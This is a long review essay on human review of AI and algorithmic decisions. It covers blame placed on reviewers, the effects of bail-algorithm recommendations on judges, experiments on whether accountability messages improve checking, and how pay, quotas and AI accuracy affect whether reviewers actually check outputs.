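Other experiments show that people can place substantial blame on machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, participants blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes when each drove alone. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active than when it was switched off. When someone behaved selfishly on advice, however, participants in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one.

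Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control. It seems to matter little whether the human could have used that control well. Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* accepted that a driver had become less aware and less able to intervene, in some cases only because the driver's mind had wandered, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

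That is much harsher than the control condition would allow. Giving reviewers an override button they have no time to use may only add to the blame they receive.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a summary of two experiments with 780 people, studies the situation closest to that of a reviewer at work. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants blamed the nurse about equally whether the nurse had to authorise the AI's decisions or only intervene when necessary. Some participants read that the system met two conditions for meaningful human control: it responded to the reasons that people would consider decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood it. Those who read that it did not meet these conditions put more blame on the IT staff who had designed the system and the board that had commissioned it, but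 did not blame the nurse less.

The people higher up were also blamed, so the nurse was not quite a moral crumple zone. But evidence against them did not help the nurse. A reviewer may therefore not be cleared even when everyone learns how badly her employer designed the job.

Reviewers may judge their own responsibility differently than jurors do. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action could also have rejected it, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions.

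A reviewer whose only real choice is to click "approve" may feel little responsibility for the result and later learn that others consider her largely responsible.

### Why agreement is usually safer

Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI's alarm but is not certain. If she rejects the alarm and is right, the patient benefits and no jury hears about it. If she rejects it and is wrong, she faces the harshest judgement found in Bernstein's experiments. If she accepts it and it is false, she can say that the AI supported her decision, which made doctors look more reasonable in the chemotherapy experiment. Accepting the alarm is therefore safer for her unless she is confident that it is wrong.

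Accepting the AI's alarm is not always safer for the patient. In the stroke case, accepting a false alarm could mean withholding a drug the patient needs. The radiology experiments did not ask participants to judge that mistake, so they might punish it too.

The incentive to agree with the AI is weaker when it calls a scan normal. Agreeing gave the radiologist no clear advantage over working without AI, and a jury is unlikely to blame a radiologist who finds something the AI missed. Expected blame should therefore make reviewers more reluctant to dismiss alarms than to raise them. That may be good in an emergency department, where a missed bleed can do far more harm than an unnecessary second look. It is much worse in an insurance company, where the "alarm" might be a recommendation to refuse care.

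Jurors might be much less forgiving of a reviewer who agreed with the AI without looking at the scan. The experiments above did not test this directly, which is their most important gap. But a reviewer who approves unread output still benefits from having agreed with the system as long as nobody finds out.

### A natural experiment in Kentucky

Studies of mock jurors can show the blame a reviewer could face, but not whether fear of blame changes her decisions. The best evidence on that comes from judges who set bail, the conditions for releasing someone from jail before trial. A judge may end up in the newspapers for releasing a defendant who then commits a serious crime, but rarely for jailing someone who would have behaved well, because nobody can prove that the person would have.

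Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 with a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to predict whether the person would miss court or be arrested again. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. An officer then phoned a judge, who might hear the risk level but not the score. The judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to be released.

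In June 2011, a new law, HB463, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

This is unusually useful because organisations tend to introduce a risk score and a recommendation together. If decisions then change, it is hard to know whether people learned from the score or responded to being told what to do. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels, so the recommendation added an instruction but very little information about the defendant.

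Before the law took effect, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised this rate by about 15 percentage points compared with high-risk defendants, a relative increase of roughly 50%. Judges still often overrode the law's recommendation, requiring money bail in about half of the cases where it recommended against it.

But part of that increase may have come from the risk levels after all. Before the law, officers and judges could leave them out of the call, while afterwards they had to discuss them. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the cut-off for high risk. Someone who scores 13 is almost as risky as someone who scores 14, but only the first gets a recommendation for lenient bail. The calculation has three steps:

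1. After the law, crossing from 14 to 13 raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Some of this gap had other causes, because a score of 13 also earns the label "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants who score 14 are more likely to have an earlier felony conviction.
2. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
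3. Some judges had not been using the risk levels before the law, so the 6.2 points may still include some effect of the labels. The cut-off between low and moderate risk helps here, because the recommendation is the same on both sides of it. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

If *L* is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation is therefore:

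recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*

*L* is at most about 8.1 points, because 80% of it can't exceed the 6.5-point gap from before the law. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Among defendants who scored 14, 16% got lenient bail, so the effect is a relative increase of about 30–40% for cases near the cut-off.

The estimate is a little less certain than its precision suggests, because there were less than three months of data from before the law and the calculation assumes that judges had used the risk levels equally often at both cut-offs. But a simpler check supports the result. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had none of the risk factors on the checklist, so a judge hardly needed a label to know they were low risk. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them as well, from 66%.

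### Did the recommendation protect judges?

Albright explains the change with a simple model in which judges care about their reputations. A judge requires money bail when:

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of a bad release

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant considers what she expects to suffer personally if the release goes badly. If a recommendation only conveyed information about risk, it should have changed nothing, because the judges already had the risk levels. But if a judge can answer complaints about a bad release by pointing to the recommendation, she expects to suffer less and should release more defendants without requiring payment. With the recommendations, more defendants were released without paying at every score from 0 to 13.

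The model fits the results, but other explanations would fit too. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have decided that the legislature was right about bail, or found it easier to go along than to give a reason on the phone. The court records don't show what the judges were thinking, and Albright says only that her results are consistent with reduced liability.

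Her direct evidence for fear of blame is anecdotal. In New York City, judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described a similar worry about going against a program that predicts self-harm: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk".

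The Kentucky recommendation also came from the state legislature, which gives a judge more protection from blame than most reviewers can expect from a software company. It also went against the judges' usual caution. A recommendation that matches what a nervous judge already wants to do, such as keep someone in jail, might have a different effect.

### Judges before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections, when they had more reason than usual to worry about blame. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly after the vote, their decisions went back to normal.

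Election pressure is a much better explanation than learned trust in the algorithm, which is unlikely because the judges would have had no reason to stop trusting it after the vote. But the pressure may have made them harsher in general, in which case they might have detained more of these defendants even without a recommendation.

The extra compliance barely changed pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. More public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often, but there is little sign that it made them use it better. Some people stayed in jail because the judges were more cautious at certain times.

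### Would more overriding be better?

A serious objection to these concerns is that, if the algorithm makes better decisions than its reviewers, fear of blame may do some good by discouraging them from interfering.

Strong evidence supports the objection. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges' overrides of a bail algorithm that a large mid-Atlantic city had used for years. A strict judge usually sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, for example, the algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides helped only if the 70 she released committed less misconduct than the algorithm's 70.

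Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if a judge had released him. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants and released different shares of them. The researchers used those differences to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

The researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by flipping a coin. Results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or only missed court dates, so the judges were not just pursuing a different goal.

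Yet the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A court therefore could not identify its best reviewers by counting overrides.

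Fear of blame may have caused some of the bad overrides. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other people who were clearly low risk. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that the change would also make sense if the judges expected more scrutiny after such a case. If so, fear of blame can push a reviewer away from the algorithm as well as towards it, depending on which choice would look worse in the news.

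Fear of blame can deter good overrides as well as bad ones, so there is little reason to welcome it even if most overrides are bad. A judge who knows something important that the algorithm doesn't has as much to lose from a visible mistake as one who is guessing. When judges followed the algorithm more closely before elections, misconduct did not fall noticeably, as it should have if fear mainly deterred bad overrides.

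Predicting whether a stranger will commit a crime is also unusually hard, and simple statistics often do well at it. Many reviewers have an easier job. Debby Day caught nurses' mistakes at Cigna by opening the file and being willing to say they were wrong, which did not require her to be better than anyone at forecasting.

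## Does telling reviewers they are accountable make them check?

Telling reviewers they are accountable sometimes makes them check more carefully, but just stating that the decision is their responsibility has had little measurable effect in recent experiments. Accountability seems to work better when people know in advance that someone will ask how they reached a decision or find out whether it was right. Some people check carefully because they already feel responsible, and it isn't clear that an employer can create that feeling by telling people they are responsible.

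Telling reviewers they are accountable is still an attractive remedy because it is easy to add a sentence to a form or a training course. Most experiments on the question vary what people are told about their responsibility but leave out the pay, targets and fear of jurors that also influence reviewers at work.

### Accountability in the cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who had documented automation bias on flight simulators, also tested whether accountability reduces it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), they gave participants an imperfect automated aid in a simulated cockpit. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Both kinds of accountability gave them a reason to look for the aid's mistakes, which Cigna's speed scorecard did not.

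*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. The result fits the cockpit experiment, though the sample was very small for four groups.

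When the cockpit researchers ran a similar experiment with professional pilots of modern airliners, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) each report this association among both students and pilots. The two reports come from the same research group and may overlap, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

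Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, so the association doesn't show that feeling accountable made the pilots careful. The experimenters controlled only the accountability they imposed, and imposing it did not change performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel so responsible for an aircraft that a researcher's reminder adds little.

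When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they also tended to "remember" evidence that they expected but that had not been there. So if an employer asks reviewers whether they checked, they may sincerely but wrongly say yes.

### A warning about errors

*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) compared a message about responsibility with a warning about the system's mistakes. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played human resources staff filling two jobs, one in marketing and one at a psychosocial facility. For each job, a dashboard rated ten applicants and the participants chose five. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening applicants' individual pages.

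A control group read only about how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was therefore essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that the GDPR required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. The second and third groups were both told to check, but for different reasons.

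The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, people in the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed pages about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 in the control group. The responsibility group opened about 10, which was not a statistically significant increase.

The responsibility message changed the reasons people gave for checking the dashboard. The group that received it averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale when asked whether they had checked because they felt responsible under the GDPR, against 2.6 in the control group. But click records showed no clear difference in how much the two groups had checked.

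Neither message clearly improved the choices. All three groups picked just over four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. The warned group may also have checked the wrong material. For the second job, its checking increased most clearly in the transcripts of chatbot interviews about personality, while the planted errors were visible on the applicants' main pages. Even so, the warned group rated its decisions more highly than the control group rated its own.

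The experiment was too small to show that responsibility messages do nothing, since the estimate for the first job is compatible with anything from about four fewer detailed pages to eight more. The evidence for the warning isn't overwhelming either, because it made a significant difference on only four of the 18 measures of checking. But people who opened more of the applicants' pages tended to make better choices, so checking seems to have been worthwhile.

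A warning might work better than a statement of responsibility because it makes people aware that there is something to find. Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulation in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. But warnings still leave much of the problem unsolved, as Skitka's study of vigilance showed.

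### A reminder when the doctor and the AI disagree

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested responsibility messages on professionals doing something close to their normal work. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing exam.

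For each case, the physicians first gave their own diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. They then saw a diagnosis and an explanation from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, the physician could keep or change the original diagnosis.

Three of the groups first read a statement about how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers. One statement gave the physician full responsibility, and another divided it equally. The third group had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, in which reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such arrangement.

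| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 4 points |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, but the estimate is imprecise. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nine percentage points worse than the control group to ten points better. A hospital may benefit from telling its doctors they are fully responsible for AI-assisted diagnoses, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a benefit.

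Equal responsibility may have done harm. Accuracy was almost ten points lower than in the control group, although that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The gap between confidence and accuracy was clearly larger, so these physicians' confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. Liu and Wu suggest that the physicians may have left some of the thinking to the AI, but did not measure this.

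The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points, or a little more than one extra correct diagnosis per physician. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 points. Even the low end would be valuable in a hospital, but small experiments that find large effects often overestimate them. The four-point gap between confidence and accuracy is also surprisingly small, since one lucky guess on a ten-case test raises a physician's accuracy by ten points. Both results need to be repeated in a larger experiment.

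It isn't clear that responsibility had much to do with the improvement. A message that appears when a doctor and an AI disagree gives the doctor a reason to reconsider, whatever its wording. To separate this effect from that of responsibility, Liu and Wu would have needed another group that saw a neutral reminder, such as "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's. Please look at the case again." They also describe giving each group, before the final decision, a prompt that matched its responsibility statement, so the groups' prompts may have differed in wording as well as timing.

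All four groups were similarly accurate before they saw the AI's advice. The equal-responsibility group and the group with reminders then agreed with the AI, and changed their diagnoses, more often than the other two groups. Yet the equal-responsibility group finished with the lowest accuracy and the group with reminders with the highest. Perhaps the reminders helped physicians distinguish good advice from bad, but this is hard to check because the paper does not report how often ChatGPT was right.

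The reminders would also do little about the worst kind of nominal review, in which a doctor approves the AI's diagnosis without reading the case. Liu and Wu required the physicians to make their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. A doctor who hasn't read the case has no diagnosis to compare with the AI's, so she never disagrees with it and never triggers a reminder. Nor would the reminders catch cases in which the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. Liu and Wu add that doctors might start to ignore the reminders over time, as people do with other frequent alerts.

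### Responsibility without a choice

Liu and Wu did not measure whether their physicians felt responsible, but Faas and colleagues measured this feeling in their drone experiment. Participants left with only one available action felt less responsible for the final crash, and felt that they had known less about the situation and done less to cause it. These results suggest that feeling responsible depends partly on having a real choice, which a message about accountability would not have given these participants.

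Yet the people with one option made more accurate decisions than the other groups, and made them faster. In the first nine emergencies, the AI never ruled out the correct action, so a person with one option could succeed just by clicking on it. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy.

How responsible reviewers feel therefore doesn't prove whether review works. But the experiment used an AI that was always right until the last round. If the AI had sometimes left people only a dangerous action, their willingness to reject it would have mattered much more, and people very rarely rejected an action. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add "pseudo-choices", which look like control but do not help the person prevent harm.

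Accountability can also mean different things to a reviewer. She may take the blame for mistakes, have her work monitored, or be able to challenge the AI's output. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan to test these separately on about 400 people forecasting product demand. The project, due to run until December 2027, also includes an experiment on whether people rely less on an AI when they are responsible for its errors than when a separate analytics team is. Until such results are available, an employer can't assume that threatening reviewers with blame has the same effect as monitoring their work.

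### When accountability improves thinking

Older research, mostly on human judgement without automation, helps to explain these mixed results. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their judgement.

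Tetlock made a similar point in an interview with Government Executive (2017). He added that people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

These conditions make the easy responses less useful. An employee who knows what her boss thinks can just agree, and one who has already taken a position can put her effort into defending it. An employee who expects questions from someone whose views she doesn't know has to anticipate objections, so she looks for weaknesses in her own reasoning. In one of Tetlock's early experiments, on a legal case, this kind of accountability improved people's memory of the evidence and stopped them from giving extra weight to what they read first.

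Many reviewers work under nearly the opposite conditions. They often know what their managers want, as Debby Day did when hers told her to work faster. The managers may have bought the AI system and promised savings from it. An organisation may ask for an explanation only after a complaint, when the reviewer has already approved the output and has a decision to defend.

Evidence from advertising supports the worry about a known audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, and not always the most accurate information. Similarly, a reviewer who answers to an enthusiastic buyer of AI may learn to accept the AI's output.

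But Lerner and Tetlock's conditions don't explain everything. The responsibility group in *Check the box!* knew beforehand that it would have to explain its reasoning, and nobody told it which applicants to prefer. Both conditions should have encouraged careful checking. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people do better when they are responsible for the process rather than the outcome, but they had already told this group to expect questions about its process.

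Their other explanation is more convincing. People in a laboratory expect researchers to evaluate them, so even the control group may have felt accountable. A reviewer approving her ten-thousandth claim has much less reason to think that anyone is watching, so a credible promise to question her might have a larger effect. Kupfer and colleagues never asked the questions they had promised, which was harmless in a one-time experiment, but reviewers at work would soon notice if nobody questioned them and stop believing the promise.

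The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) considers accountability as a remedy for American intelligence failures, such as not predicting the 9/11 attacks. It calls accountability "no panacea" and says that any promising scheme needs carefully controlled field trials. This advice also applies to an organisation about to add a responsibility statement to its approval screen. The organisation could first show the statement to half of its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

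### Judging the process or the result

Many researchers have preferred process accountability to outcome accountability because pressure over results can make people anxious without helping them. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants a hit and needs to know how to get one. Their findings, from participants who judged other people's attitudes, are part of the evidence that answering for outcomes can make thinking less complex. The National Academies also cite their work as evidence that accountability can improve calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

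Process accountability has also produced disappointing results. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) found that people who had to justify how they made their judgements were no more accurate and did not change their approach.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so people had little chance to learn from their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared accountability for outcomes with accountability for process over ten months in a forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be held accountable for outcomes, process or both. The forecasters estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test, and could change their estimates until each question closed. All had the same training in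 good forecasting practice.

People in the outcome group received scores for accuracy alone. People in the process group received a score out of 100, half of which came from behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years: how often they updated a forecast, how many links they included in their explanations, how many news stories they opened and how many substantial comments they wrote. Other forecasters supplied the other half by rating how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the training. People in the combined group received both scores, weighted equally.

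Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, it is:

Brier score = (*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave each answer, and *o* is 1 for the answer that proved right and 0 for the other. A forecaster who gave the right answer a 75% chance scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. One who always says 50% scores 0.5, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

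When the researchers averaged the forecasts in each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the combined group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. On questions with two answers, these scores equal those from always giving the right answer a probability of about 63%, 61% and 59%. The differences are modest, but the outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. One likely reason is that people who answered for results had more freedom to drop methods that weren't working.

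Process accountability, by contrast, did more to help other forecasters. Those who read an explanation from the process group changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for explanations from the combined group and 8.2% for those from the outcome group. These changes usually improved their forecasts, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. The combined group therefore kept most of this benefit, and its members' own forecasts were about as accurate as the outcome group's.

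The tournament also included forecasters who were not held accountable. They did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a comparable outcome-accountable group. Chang and colleagues caution that they did not assign people to this condition at random. These forecasters also received no training or feedback. Training seems to have mattered little, since outcome-accountable forecasters without it did as well as those with it, but the lack of feedback may explain part of the gap.

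Feedback is also the main difficulty in applying the tournament's findings to human review of AI. About three questions were settled each month, so the forecasters found out whether they had been right. A doctor who wrongly approves an insurance denial may never find out, because few patients appeal. If her employer judges her only by the mistakes that come to light, it will mostly measure which patients complained. Outcome accountability makes more sense if the employer plants known errors or rechecks a random sample of decisions, so that a missed mistake counts whether or not it hurts anyone.

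Process accountability can cover every decision, including those whose results nobody learns. But reviewers can earn a good process score without thinking. If an employer counts how many files a reviewer opens, she can open each one without reading it. The tournament's designers reduced this problem by keeping the exact behavioural measures secret and having people judge the explanations, with an average of almost eleven raters for each one. Few employers could afford that for routine approvals, though they could do something similar for a small sample.

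There is therefore a stronger case for holding reviewers accountable for both outcomes and process than the accuracy scores alone provide. Checks on outcomes would expose a reviewer who opens every file without reading it, and questions about process would help distinguish a careful reviewer who missed a difficult error from one who never looked. The tournament is only indirect evidence for combining them, because its forecasters made their own predictions rather than reviewing a machine's answers.

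## How do pay, targets and workload quotas affect checking?

Pay, targets and quotas can make it sensible for a reviewer to approve AI output without reading it, even when a check would be worth far more to her employer than it costs. The reviewer does the work of checking, but most of the benefit goes to other people. An employer can give reviewers more reason to check by tracing more missed errors back to them or by paying them for the errors they catch. Patients and former staff accuse two large American insurers of setting targets that left reviewers worse off if they reviewed carefully.

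### When does a check pay?

Consider a reviewer who cares only about her own income. Checking an output saves her money only if the output is wrong, she would spot the error, someone would otherwise have traced it to her, and she would have suffered for it. She should therefore check when:

*p* × *d* × *t* × *F* > *c*

- *p* is the chance that the output is wrong
- *d* is the chance that a check catches the error
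- *t* is the chance that someone traces a missed error to her
- *F* is what a traced error costs her, for example in lost pay
- *c* is what the check costs her

Suppose that 2% of outputs are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and someone traces 5% of missed errors to the reviewer, each of which costs her $2,000. Checking an output saves her an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $1.60, but it takes five minutes, which is worth $3.33 at $40 an hour. She therefore approves the output without reading it.

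If each error costs the reviewer's employer $5,000, the same check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80 to the employer, or 24 times its cost. Raising *t* from 5% to 25% would increase the reviewer's gain to $8, and she would start checking. Raising the penalty to $10,000 would have the same effect in theory, but few employees could pay it.

These figures are illustrative, and the rule is incomplete. Many reviewers take pride in their work or do not want to hurt anyone, so they check even when checking isn't worthwhile under the rule. The rule also treats every missed check as a choice, but some are probably lapses of attention, like those of the students Skitka studied.

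The form of pay determines *c*, what a reviewer loses by making a check. A reviewer paid per file loses about $3.33 by spending five minutes on a check, because she could have finished other files in that time. A reviewer paid by the hour loses nothing except effort, unless her manager sets a quota. If she has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has 2 minutes 24 seconds for each, and a five-minute check uses up the time for two. What she loses by checking then depends on what happens to people who miss the quota.

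An employer can also penalise the override itself. If rejecting an output costs the reviewer an amount *O*, she pays it only when her check finds something, so the rule becomes:

*p* × *d* × (*t* × *F* − *O*) > *c*

In the example, *t* × *F* is $100. If an override costs her more than that, perhaps by damaging her performance rating, she loses by finding an error. She would then be better off not checking even if checking took no time, so giving her more time for each file would not help.

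### How a better system can reduce checking

A more accurate system lowers the error rate *p*, which gives the reviewer less reason to check. With the figures above, she stops checking once *p* falls below about 4.2% ($3.33 ÷ $80).

Suppose an update cuts the system's error rate from 5% to 2%. Before the update, the reviewer gains $4 from each check, so she reads everything and catches four errors in five, which leaves errors in 1% of outputs. After the update, she no longer gains from checking, so she reads nothing and 2% of outputs go through with an error. That is twice as many as before, even though the system makes fewer than half as many mistakes. If the update had cut the error rate to 0.5%, fewer errors would get through than before, even with nobody reading.

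The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled a related problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which an organisation decides whether a person or an AI has the final say, and the person has to work to find out which option is best. In their model, a very reliable AI weakens the person's motive to do that work, so an organisation that needs the effort may do better by giving the person more authority, or even by investing less in the AI's reliability. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

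Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a simple model in which a recruiter can accept an AI's advice or make the effort to find the right answer for certain. She makes the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds the effort required, which is the rule above with *d*, *t* and *F* all set to 1. She checks everything if the AI is useless and nothing if it is perfect, so errors occur between these extremes. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real effort doesn't guarantee the right answer, but argues that a more realistic model would keep the same tension.

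He then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold, and he could mark their answers because the applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested adults' skills. He randomly gave the recruiters no AI or one of three versions, and told them how accurate theirs was. The first twelve applications were practice. On the other 32, the averages for recruiters who had passed an attention check were approximately:

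| AI's accuracy | Followed its advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about eleven seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% version, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not click on significantly more of the applicant's details, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking or rereading.

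The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that gave recruiters credit for being confident when they were right. The group with the weaker AI scored higher on it, about 7.4 to 7.2, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection, that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have done better to follow all its advice without checking. They would have been right 85% of the time, over ten percentage points more often than they were. The same was true of recruiters with the perfect AI, who rejected about 15% of its advice and were wrong each time.

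Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the company as "very pleased" with the candidates the 85% AI chose but only "pleased" with those the other AI chose, and said that the better AI had made "a few" mistakes rather than "some". This wording may have changed the recruiters' behaviour more than the numbers did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the time result.

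Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters did better than their less experienced colleagues with the 75% AI and worse with the other two, because they were more inclined to trust themselves. The value of checking therefore depends on whether the reviewer's corrections are better than the answers they replace. The simple rule ignores this because it assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

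### Fact-checking with a confident AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both effects in a larger experiment. They asked 1,501 American adults to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates against the known answers, so that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and greater accuracy also raised the chance of winning $20.

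Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This was reasonable given how they were paid. Excluding the $20 prize, a check that always found the truth would add 17.5 cents to a participant's expected pay if the AI's estimate was 50%, but less than 2 cents if it was 95%.

In a second round with 2,000 people, seeing the AI's estimates cut the average time per statement from 48 to 45 seconds but raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort hardly affected the quality of what people found out for themselves, except on statements that the AI rated false with high confidence.

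Overconfidence did more harm. First-round participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. People gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimates but far too much to their own research, so they overrode the AI's confident estimates too often. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Radiologists in an earlier study judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight, so the finding may not apply to professionals.

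The best arrangement in the study let the AI decide alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people who could see the estimate. This raised accuracy to 74.9% and used less than half as much human time as having people decide every case with the AI's help. The arrangement avoids the incentive problem because people are no longer asked to check outputs that are probably right, and can spend their time on cases where a check is most likely to matter.

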